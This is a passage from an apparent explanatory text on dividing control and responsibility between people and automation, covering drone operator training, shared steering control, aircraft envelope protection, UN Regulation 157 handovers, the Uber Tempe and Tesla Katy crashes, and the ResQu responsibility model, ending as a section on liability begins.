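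In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) used STPA-Coordination at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment to study a five-day course that certifies military drone operators. The course included a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. The trainees managed up to three drones and took turns in two roles. The mission operator assigned and monitored tasks, while the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries. The drones could avoid collisions and carry out some tasks by themselves.

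The researchers used voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. Their analysis centred on two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted the first, and the trainees completed the second in poor visibility under low cloud. Three problems stood out:

- **Unclear authority.** Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a colleague was giving an order or making a suggestion, particularly when they were switching roles. This delayed some tasks.
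- **Too many alerts.** Messages such as "new detection" were useful, but with several drones in the air they sometimes overwhelmed trainees, who then missed other cues or responded late.
- **Unpredictable automation.** Trainees were unsure which sensor a drone would favour and whether it would continue with a task. The drones' fallback procedures nevertheless worked reliably when a radio link failed or a battery ran low.

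The first problem is easy to miss in a diagram with a single human at the top. Both trainees had legitimate authority over the drones, but it was unclear which of them was in charge at that moment. A drone could carry out every command correctly and still do something one of them did not expect.

Stensrud and colleagues recommend an interface that shows each task's status and who has the authority to command it, along with filters that prioritize important alerts. They also recommend more varied training scenarios and stronger fallback systems.

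The recommendations fit the problems, but the study gives only weak support for the method. The researchers chose STPA-Coordination because of coordination problems they had already seen on the course, so the analysis organised known problems more than it predicted new ones. Stensrud and colleagues conclude that the resulting design constraints and training directly improved coordination, but they report no measurements from before and after the changes. They also say that less structured methods could not have produced such a complete analysis, but they did not try one for comparison.

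None of these projects has shown that its method reduces accidents, which would be hard to show for any single system because serious accidents are rare and designers change many things at once. Researchers could more easily test whether the methods predict problems. Before the next drone course, for example, analysts could list the unsafe combinations they expect, and people who had not seen the list could then record the problems that occur in flight. To test the remedies, instructors could give the clearer interface to half of the trainees and compare how often each group misunderstood who was in command.

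## Dividing and transferring authority during operation

When a driver swerves around a ladder and the lane-centring system steers back towards it, the car's design determines which way the wheels turn. Designers can assign the steering to one party in advance, average the two commands, let both apply force to the same steering wheel, set limits that one party can't cross, or transfer control between them by a fixed procedure. Each method prevents some dangerous disagreements but can create others.

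### Deciding in advance

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people do better than machines, such as improvising and using judgement, and what machines do better than people, such as reacting fast and repeating a task exactly. A designer who follows the list gives each task to whichever is better at it. Sheridan and Verplank later described ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The level chosen also determines whether the person or the computer has the final say when they disagree. At one level, the computer suggests an action and waits for approval. At a higher level, it acts unless the person stops it in time, and at the highest it ignores the person.

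Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 that this way of thinking assumes a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the person's job unchanged. In practice, the person gets new work, such as setting up the machine, monitoring it and deciding when to step in. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to think less about who does what and more about how people and machines will work together. The General Motors and MIT parking study supports their objection, because the number of unsafe driver actions hardly changed as the car took over more of the task.

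The relative strengths of driver and automation can also change within a second. Lane centring may hold a lane more steadily than most drivers for hours, but when a ladder falls into the road, the driver is the better judge of where to steer. Designers still have to allocate authority, because the software needs a rule for what to do when the driver turns the wheel. Dekker and Woods's objection is strongest against designers who think their work is finished once they have divided up the tasks.

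### Averaging two safe commands

One possible rule is to give both parties a share of the steering. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, review systems that use this formula:

command = λ × (driver's input) + (1 − λ) × (automation's input)

The weight λ is the driver's share of control. At 1 the driver has full control, and at 0 the automation does. Designers can fix λ or let it change during the drive, for instance when the driver seems to need help.

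Suppose the ladder lies in the middle of the lane, and the car must move at least 2 metres to either side to clear it. This car's automation can swerve, unlike ordinary lane centring. The driver steers to pass 3 metres to the left, while the automation steers to pass 2.5 metres to the right. Either manoeuvre alone would be safe. But if each has half the control, and left is negative, the combined movement is 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 2.5 = −0.25 metres, so the car moves 25 centimetres to the left and hits the ladder.

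| Driver's share (λ) | Car's sideways movement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 m left | Clears the ladder |
| 0.9 | 2.45 m left | Clears the ladder |
| 0.8 | 1.9 m left | Hits it |
| 0.5 | 0.25 m left | Hits it |
| 0.05 | 2.23 m right | Clears the ladder |
| 0 | 2.5 m right | Clears the ladder |

Any share between about 0.09 and 0.82 causes a collision, so giving the driver somewhat more weight would not solve the problem.

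Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, blames this failure on the formula's assumption that the person and the automation each have only one possible plan. A designer could add a guard that ignores unsafe human inputs. This would help when a driver looks up from a phone, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel towards oncoming traffic. But the guard could also leave a car stuck when it has to merge into heavy traffic. The driver may see another driver making room, while the automation finds no gap it rates as safe and overrides every attempt to merge.

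Trautman instead proposes considering several possible plans for each party and choosing the most probable combination. In a simplified version of the ladder example, the automation assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right-hand route, 0.4 to the left-hand route, and 0 to driving straight on. From the driver's steering, it estimates a 0.9 probability that the driver wants to go left and 0.1 that they want to go right. Multiplying the two probabilities for each route gives 0.36 for left and 0.06 for right, so the car goes left.

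This works only if the automation has recognised the ladder. If its camera has missed the ladder, the system may give driving straight on the highest probability and overrule a driver who is right. Trautman proves that the method is optimal, but the proof applies to his mathematical model of the people, the machine and their surroundings. His driving examples are thought experiments, so they don't show how often a real car would have the right model.

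### Steering through forces in the wheel

The driver and the automation can also apply force to the steering wheel at the same time. Wang and colleagues call this direct shared control, and researchers often call it haptic, meaning the driver feels it. The driver can increase their share of control by gripping harder, and they feel any disagreement with the automation as it happens. In a steer-by-wire car that mixes the two inputs in software, the driver may notice a disagreement only from where the car goes.

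*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared haptic control with traded control in a driving simulator. Twenty-four drivers repeatedly overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane road. The car kept a constant 50 kilometres per hour, so drivers controlled only the steering. In every automated trial, the automation at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Under traded control, a driver who turned the wheel with more than a slight force took over the steering completely. The automation gradually resumed steering after the driver had eased off for a second.

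With haptic control, drivers reacted sooner (by 1.33 standard deviations), had a lower peak steering force (by 0.57) and kept a longer time to collision (by 0.35). The experiment found no evidence that the driver and the automation pushed against each other less.

The large difference in reaction time may come partly from how the researchers measured it. Under haptic control, they counted a reaction when the driver began to push against the automation, but under traded control they counted it when the driver gained authority. The time to collision avoids this problem and is more relevant to safety, but it showed a smaller effect. The drivers also knew that the automation might fail, and it failed in every automated trial, so the results may not apply to drivers whose automation has worked perfectly for months. George and colleagues treat the findings as preliminary.

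Drivers who reacted more slowly tended to rate their control higher, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A carmaker therefore can't treat drivers' reports of feeling in control as evidence that they will recover in time.

There is also some evidence that haptic control improves on manual driving. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) describes a 2011 experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid a collision. The collision rate was 15.2% with haptic control and 21.2% with manual steering.

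### Limits that move with the fault

Some systems adjust the automation's authority according to the person's workload. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, point out that faulty automation can change the measurements meant to restrain it.

Suppose a system lets the automation change a pilot's workload by at most 20% from its recent level. A fault raises the workload from 100 to 120. The recent level is now 120, so the limit rises to 144, and if the workload reaches 144, the limit rises to about 173. The automation never breaks the rule, but the pilot ends up with far more work than the designer intended. If the system calculated the limit from the pilot's workload without assistance, the limit would have stayed at 120.

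Uzun and Yildiz apply this idea with barrier functions. A barrier function *b* is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller must keep the rate of change of *b* at or above −γ*b*, where γ is a constant. With γ = 5, as in their simulation, *b* may fall by at most 1 per second when it is 0.2, by at most 0.1 per second when it is 0.02, and not at all at zero. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it must approach, and it can't cross.

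The method has four parts:

1. When the automation switches on, the computer starts simulating the same pilot and aircraft without assistance. The simulated pilot tries to follow the same flight path as the real one.
2. The computer estimates the simulated pilot's workload from the size of their control inputs and how quickly these change. It sets an upper and a lower limit around this workload. The lower limit matters because too little work could cost the pilot their awareness of the situation.
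3. Another barrier keeps the state of the real pilot and aircraft close to the simulated one. This bounds how much the assistance can affect the workload, and the computer uses the bound to set the distance between the two limits.
4. The computer applies the assistance closest to what the automation requested that satisfies all three barriers. No assistance at all always satisfies them, so the computer always has a permissible choice.

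The researchers simulated an F-16 fighter whose pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle. The table shows the change in tracking error when the pilot had assistance, compared with flying alone. A minus sign means the aircraft followed the target more closely.

| Assistance | Without the barriers | With the barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
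| Stuck at one command | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The barriers greatly reduced the harm from every fault, but they also removed more than half the benefit of properly working assistance. An earlier method by Uzun and Yildiz calculated its limits from the assisted aircraft and let those limits shift with the drifting command.

The baseline used the same equations as the simulated pilot, so it predicted exactly what that pilot would have done alone. A real pilot would be less predictable. The computer also has to know which path the pilot intends to follow, which would be hard in a sudden evasive manoeuvre. Gusts would move the real aircraft away from the simulated one even if the automation had no fault. The method also relies on the pilot being able to fly safely alone, so withdrawing assistance would be a poor fallback in a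 car whose driver had fallen asleep.

### Can the pilot exceed the limits?

Aircraft designers also limit what pilots can do through flight envelope protection, which Airbus and Boeing have approached differently. On an Airbus A320 in normal operation, the computers limit the bank angle to 67 degrees, the angle of attack to a set maximum and, with the flaps and slats retracted, the load on the aircraft to 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g). The pilot can't exceed these limits however far they move the sidestick. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel resists when the bank passes about 35 degrees, but the pilot can overcome the resistance and bank further.

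With hard limits, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. Boeing's approach lets the crew exceed the limits in an emergency that the designers did not foresee. Its supporters can point to the Boeing 747 that lost engine power and dived in 1985. The aircraft reached about 5 g during the recovery, twice the Airbus limit, and landed badly damaged. But the crew may not have needed such a high load to recover, and Airbus-style protection might have prevented the roll that started the dive.

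A hard limit also depends on accurate measurements. In 2008, incorrect angle-of-attack data caused the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to push its nose down during cruise. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. More than 100 people were injured. MCAS was also vulnerable to incorrect measurements, although pilots could counter its movements.

An Airbus drops some protections when its computers detect certain failures, to avoid acting on bad data. The pilots must then notice the change and fly without limits they may be used to, as the crew of Air France 447 had to. Hard limits make most sense for preventing stalls, because a crew almost never has a reason to stall the aircraft. The case for letting pilots exceed a limit is stronger for structural loads, because doing so may damage the aircraft but prevent a crash.

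### Handover under UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping at level 3, where the driver must take over on request. It originally covered speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour and now allows up to 130, provided that faster systems can change lanes during a fallback manoeuvre. The regulation treats a handover as a timed sequence:

| Stage | Time after the request | What happens |
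|---|---|---|
| Request | 0 seconds | The car gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration. It continues driving and turns off films and other entertainment on its screens |
| Escalation | 4 seconds at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel |
| Response | At any point | The driver steers, brakes or accelerates while holding the wheel, or just takes hold of it |
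| Confirmation | Before the system switches off | If the driver has only taken hold of the wheel, the system checks that their eyes or head are directed at the driving |
| Fallback manoeuvre | 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop |

For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal maximum for the fallback manoeuvre, takes about another 160 metres. The car must make the request more than half a kilometre before the event, unless it slows down while waiting for the driver.

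For an unexpected event, such as a load falling from a lorry, the system must request that the driver take over as soon as it detects the problem. This may leave far less than ten seconds, so the car can't depend on the driver and has to brake hard or steer away by itself if a collision is imminent. After a severe failure, it may begin the fallback manoeuvre immediately.

Ten seconds is more than many takeovers require, but a driver who has fallen asleep may not respond at all. The car must check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate movements. It can take up to 30 seconds to determine that the driver is unavailable, warn them for up to 15 seconds, and then wait at least ten more before it begins the fallback manoeuvre. The driver could be asleep for nearly a minute before the car begins to stop. This delay would be unacceptable at level 2, but here the automation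 has to keep driving safely in the meantime.

The confirmation stage prevents the system from handing control to a driver who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone, but it can't show that the driver understands the situation.

Another rule reduces mode confusion by prohibiting the car from automatically switching to ordinary lane centring or cruise control when the system switches off. The car is allowed to reduce its steering support gradually while the driver gets used to steering again, and emergency functions remain available.

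The regulation also addresses how hard a driver must steer to override the automation, a question Monkhouse left open. The manufacturer must choose a force and duration that prevent accidental overrides, vary them according to factors that include the driver's attention, and justify the choice to the authorities. Because the regulation doesn't give a number, designs can differ, but drivers may have to learn a different threshold when they change cars.

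In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The UN regulation is number 185, and its drafters amended the fallback requirements before adoption (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### When the override is the hazard

A driver can use an override to defeat automation that is working, although designers usually treat it as the last safeguard against the automation's mistakes. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, went straight on at a junction where it should have turned right, and crashed into a house, killing a person inside. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a level 2 system, and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%.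 The car crashed at more than 70 miles per hour, on a street with a limit of 30.

According to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, the victim's relatives said the driver had told police he was using Autopilot, a different Tesla system. The newspaper also reports that the finding supports Tesla's argument that the driver's action caused the crash. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

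Whatever the finding means for liability, a hazard analyst would still ask why one pedal could completely override the automation. The car measures how far the driver has pressed the accelerator, but it doesn't measure whether they pressed it fully to escape a lorry or because they mistook it for the brake. If it treats both as deliberate commands, the override that protects a driver escaping a lorry also endangers one who meant to brake.

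Safety also depends on what the automation does after an override. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reports that accelerating disabled the system, whereas the NTSB says only that the driver overrode it. Under Regulation 157, an override is an input that takes priority while the system is still active. In a car that worked this way, a driver could control the speed while the automation kept steering. If the driver took a bend too fast, the automation might be unable to follow the road. A driver who didn't know which functions were still on could also leave the steering to a system that had switched off.

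Regulation 157 puts more restrictions on the accelerator. Pressing it may override the system's speed control, but must not stop the system from meeting the regulation's safety requirements. A firm enough press also triggers a request for the driver to take over. If the car detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may reduce or ignore that input. These rules don't apply to a level 2 system like the one in Texas. A similar rule might have helped there, but only if the car had detected in time that the road was ending.

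Ignoring the accelerator could be dangerous too. A driver stopped on a railway crossing may need full power to escape a train when the car's sensors have misclassified a flimsy barrier ahead as a wall. As a compromise, the car could limit the first press, warn the driver, and accept a second, deliberate press. Like Boeing's approach, this would make a dangerous input harder but not impossible, though it would delay the driver on the crossing. To choose between these designs, engineers would need to know how often drivers press the accelerator fully by mistake and how often they have a good reason.

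## Assigning responsibility where there is power to act

An override gives a driver authority over the car, but to prevent a crash the driver must also notice the danger, have time to respond and know what to do. A safety duty should therefore go only to someone who has the information, time, ability and authority to carry it out. The operators at Moerdijk had the authority to stop the reactor but couldn't tell that they needed to. The captain of the Qantas A330 knew the nose was dropping but at first could not raise it.

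### Duties without the means

David Woods and colleagues described the responsibility-authority double bind, in which a person is responsible for an outcome but lacks the authority to control it. Nuclear plant operators can face this when they must follow written procedures closely but are still responsible for the plant's safety. If a procedure doesn't fit the situation, they can get into trouble either for following it or for departing from it.

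Amy Pritchett and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a mismatch also creates work. When a machine performs a function but a person remains responsible for the result, the person has to monitor the machine. In Monkhouse's table for Highway Assist, this applies to four functions, including keeping the car in its lane.

When a person is responsible for a task but lacks the power to carry it out, designers can give the person what they lack or move the duty elsewhere. UN Regulation 157 moves the duty by requiring a level 3 car to monitor the road itself until the driver takes over.

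### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Uber had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo and employed an operator to sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over when necessary. The NTSB's investigation established this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
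|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 miles per hour | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification and discards her earlier movements each time, so it predicts her path badly | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises the emergency but holds back from braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow the car | Looking at the road |
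| 0.02 | Switches off when the operator steers | Takes the wheel |

Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to act in an emergency, but the car did not warn the operator when the delay began. Uber's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving.

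The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it seldom checked the cabin camera's recordings to see whether operators were paying attention.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the court imposed three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family.

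The operator had the authority to brake, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But staying attentive was difficult because Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that usually drove well, a job Bainbridge had warned that people do badly. The operator's choice to watch a show was still a serious breach of duty, but Uber could have foreseen that some operators would stop watching the road, and it had the means to check whether they did.

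### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so it may be unfair to blame anyone.

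But somebody decides to deploy such a machine, and can often foresee that it will be unpredictable. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* summarises a related objection from Sven Nyholm. On his view, a car and its human collaborators act together, but the humans should be held responsible because they set the goals and supervise. This argument is stronger for the people who deploy a machine than for those who supervise it, because a supervisor may be in a double bind. In Tempe there was no gap of the kind Matthias describes, because Uber's engineers had chosen the one-second delay and its managers had chosen to have one operator.

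Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator who had little control is wrongly blamed for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the crash of Air France Flight 447.

The nearest human is sometimes at fault, and Elish's idea doesn't specify how little control a person must have before blaming them becomes a mistake. A careless operator could therefore use it as an excuse. The Tempe crash fits the idea only in part, because the operator deserved some blame. But the operator was the only one punished criminally, although Uber had made several of the decisions that led to the crash.

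### How observers divide the blame

If Elish is right, people should tend to blame a driver even when the driver could do little. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested this with 250 people in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. Each participant read one of five versions of a story in which a car drives itself successfully for a long time, then reaches a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. The driver has been paying attention in one version and is distracted in the other four, either by the car's entertainment system or by a wandering mind, for a shorter or longer time.

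On a 100-point scale of responsibility, participants rated the car about 65 points lower than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points lower than the driver. They recognised that distracted drivers were less aware and less able to avoid the crash, yet held them about ten points more responsible than the attentive driver. A driver whose mind had wandered got about as much blame as one who had chosen to read the news.

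Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because responsibility should not exceed a person's ability to control the outcome. That reasoning does not settle the case of the driver who was reading the news, because that driver caused their own inability to control the outcome. The result for the driver whose mind wandered is stronger evidence, because people don't usually decide to daydream. But the researchers asked about responsibility broadly enough to cover several of Hart's senses, so some participants may have meant only that watching the road was the driver's job.

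Other experiments suggest that people do not simply prefer to blame humans. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) described cars with two drivers, each a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed a machine about as much as a human in the same role. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human more. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 people on driving, medical and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever agent, human or machine, had broken a norm. In the third study, more blame for one agent meant less for the other.

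Earlier studies also disagree. According to *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, one found that people held an automated car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe crash, while another found that they judged the automation more harshly.

The person's role may explain some of the disagreement. Meier and colleagues studied people and machines that each acted autonomously, whereas the driver in the takeover story was supposed to be the car's backup. A backup driver breaks a norm just by failing to take over. If so, a company can draw blame onto its customers by giving them a duty to supervise, even one they can't perform. Observers can still divide the blame, as a Florida jury did in 2025 when it assigned Tesla a third of the fault for a fatal crash.

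### Measuring a person's contribution

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer try to calculate how much a person contributes to what a joint system does. Their Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, compares how unpredictable the outcome is with how unpredictable it remains to someone who knows everything the automation did. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, divide the work into four stages:

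| Stage | Automation | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Measure up to *m* features of the surroundings | Y₁ … Yₘ | X₁ … Xₘ |
| Estimate the probability of each possible state of the surroundings | Yₐ | Xₐ |
| Choose an action | Yₛ | Xₛ |
| Carry out an action | Z, which depends on both choices and on the system's design | Z |

The person's causal responsibility for the outcome is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

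H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an outcome with possible values *z*, H(Z) = −Σ p(*z*) log₂ p(*z*). It is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 1 if there are two equally likely outcomes. The numerator is the average uncertainty that remains about the outcome once all the automation's variables are known. The result is 0 if those variables completely determine the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of them.

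The model assumes there is no random noise inside the system, so anything the automation doesn't explain must come from the person. It also assumes that the probabilities stay the same over time and that a long record of events is representative, so it doesn't apply to a person who is learning or getting tired. The model leaves out how long a decision takes, so it can't show when a person had too little time.

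Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that identifies targets automatically but leaves the final decision to an operator. They also assumed that the operator knows how reliable the automation is, makes the best use of all the information, and observes something different from what the automation measures. They described each party's accuracy by *d′*, the distance between the average readings for targets and non-targets, in standard deviations. If both parties gave the same weight to each kind of error, the operator's share of responsibility fell below 20% once the automation's *d′* was more than twice the operator's, and was close to zero above three times. Having the final decision made little difference because a rational operator follows whichever party is more accurate.

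It also made no difference whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only stop it. But in one case where the automation was three times as sensitive, the operator's share rose to between 40% and 50% if the two parties weighed errors very differently. A rational operator has less reason to follow accurate automation built around someone else's priorities.

### A veto that changes almost nothing

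Suppose software controls when driverless vehicles in a warehouse may enter a crossing that people also use. Out of 1,000 requests to enter, it clears 500 and holds 500. A supervisor may veto any clearance but sees the same camera image the software uses and has only a few seconds to decide. The supervisor vetoes one of the 500 clearances.

1. Vehicles enter 499 times and wait 501 times, so the entropy of the outcome is almost exactly 1 bit.
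2. When the software holds a vehicle, it always waits. The remaining uncertainty is 0.
3. When the software clears a vehicle, it enters 499 times out of 500. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.021 bits.
4. Half of the requests are of each kind, so the average remaining uncertainty is about 0.01 bits.
5. Dividing this by 1 bit gives the supervisor a share of about 1%.

The supervisor has formal authority over 500 entries but contributes about 1% to the pattern of outcomes. If a vehicle hits someone, a manager could truthfully say that a human had approved the entry, although the approval was nearly automatic.

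A higher share would not necessarily mean better control. If the supervisor vetoed half of all clearances by tossing a coin, the share would rise to 62%, even though the vetoes would have nothing to do with safety. The share measures how much the person changes the outcome, so an analyst has to find out separately whether those changes are improvements.

The average also hides individual events. If the single veto stopped a vehicle from killing someone, the supervisor determined the outcome on that occasion. An average of 1% helps a designer decide whether the veto is a real safeguard, but it doesn't help an investigator find out what the supervisor did on a particular day.

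### Judging a single event

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose two other measures for single events. The first compares the conclusion a person should reach from all the information with the conclusions they would reach from only the system's information and from only their own. The closer the conclusion from all the information is to the one from the person's own information, the larger the person's share of responsibility. The second measures how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew.

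In their example, an alarm indicates a fault, but the person's own observation strongly suggests that nothing is wrong. The probability of a fault is 72% based on the alarm alone, 1% based on the observation alone, and about 8% based on both. The person supplies 79% of the information by this measure, and ignoring the alarm is completely reasonable. However, there is a fault, and an investigator who knows only the outcome might blame the person for a sensible decision.

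The measure of reasonableness has a technical weakness, because the score for any action other than the best depends on the units used for payoffs. The measure divides the exponential of the chosen action's expected payoff by the exponential of the best action's expected payoff, so the best action always scores 1. In the example, accepting the alarm has an expected payoff of −8.4 points and rejecting it 7.6, so accepting scores almost 0. If the analyst counted in hundreds of points, accepting would score about 0.85.

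Calculated and perceived responsibility can differ widely in practice. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies a dairy in Israel where an alert signals that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. About once a month, a faulty sensor triggers the alert for a full tank. An operator who trusts the false alert pumps detergent into the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Checking a tank in person takes 15 minutes and costs about 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was correct.

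Alerts are correct 99.975% of the time. Even when the operator suspects that a tank still holds milk, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. The cheapest policy is always to obey, so the sensor completely determines what the operator does and the operator's ResQu share is zero. The researchers then described an operator who obeys a false alert and ruins a tank of milk, and asked five staff members who was responsible. The control-room operator among them thought the operator in the example bore little responsibility, but the other four assigned that operator most or all of it.

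Five people are too few to show how managers in general think. Pressing the button ruined the milk, so the operator's action was a cause in the ordinary sense. ResQu still assigns the operator zero responsibility because any operator following the best policy would have pressed the button too.

The shift supervisor also had a point that the operator could have called first. The calculation considers only two options, obeying the alert or doing a 15-minute inspection. When the operator suspects a false alert, obeying it has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, so a quick call to the person who last filled the tank might well be worthwhile. Adding that option could let the operator make a real contribution and give the dairy a better safeguard.

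### Do people know how much they contribute?

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested their predictions on 60 students. The students sorted rectangles by height, as if picking out defective factory products, while a red or green light gave advice. The researchers controlled the accuracy of both the students and the light. The more accurate light was right 87% of the time and the less accurate one 69%.

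| Student | Light | Predicted share for student | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the order correctly but was far off in the second row. Those students overestimated their own ability and would have done better by obeying the light. A second experiment, with 30 students, produced a similar gap. It also tested an accurate light whose designers had set it to miss almost no defects, which caused many false alarms. The students' measured share rose from 43% to 85%, because they relied less on a light set for priorities that differed from theirs.

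The students' average ratings of their own responsibility closely followed the measured shares across the six groups. However, the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the light was than on how much they had contributed. People who misjudge the automation may therefore also misjudge their own contribution.

Observers had more trouble judging responsibility. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), 30 students did a similar task while 30 others each watched one of them. With the accurate system, the students doing the task rated their responsibility at 2.5 out of 7, and the observers rated it at 3.1. With the less accurate system, the ratings were 4.5 and 4.2. The observers saw less difference between the two systems and gave the person too much credit or blame when the automation was doing most of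 the work. Managers and accident investigators are usually observers, so they may make the same mistake.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments first used "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons, often without defining it. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

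The Uber car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had a reason not to hit a pedestrian, but the software did not respond properly to a person crossing away from a crosswalk. The tracing condition is harder to judge because Uber's engineers understood the one-second delay but were not in the car, and the operator in the car got no signal that the delay had begun.

This example also shows that a single well-informed designer could satisfy the definition's tracing condition even if the driver had no realistic chance to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted the definition to cover control without direct operation, so that an automatic brake could be under meaningful human control. That makes sense for the brake, but it would also allow a company to meet the definition while putting a driver in a double bind. The conditions also don't specify how responsive a system must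 be or how much a person must understand, so two safety teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same car.

Douer and Meyer suggest using the ResQu share to measure meaningful involvement, because a person who has no effect on the outcome can't have meaningful control over it. A very low share is a good warning that a person's veto has little practical effect. But the supervisor who tosses a coin has a high share without meaningful control, and a well-designed automatic brake needs no contribution from the driver at the moment it acts.

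Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, give a definition closer to safety engineering, in which people, technology and organisation must together allow humans to keep control and avoid accidents, within the limits of human ability. They estimate that an operator typically needs between two and ten minutes to deal with an unexpected situation, and argue that nobody should blame operators who had less than three to ten minutes to understand a new situation.

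These figures are rules of thumb. The upper one comes from an alarm guideline that allows for six high-priority alarms an hour, and the lower one partly from the airline crew who landed on the Hudson River. Johnsen and Park note that driving is more structured, so the figures don't transfer directly to cars. In a control room, a designer could at least use them to check whether a person would have time to carry out a duty before assigning it. If a reactor can become dangerous 90 seconds after the first alarm, the duty to stop it should go to an automatic trip.

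## How law and courts divide liability for driver assistance

Engineers can move a safety duty to someone better able to carry it out, but only before an accident. A court rules afterwards, when the carmaker and traffic laws have already assigned the duties, and it mainly decides who pays. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned most of the fault for an accident to a driver who admitted he had not been watching the road, but it also held the carmaker liable.

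### The crash on Card Sound Road

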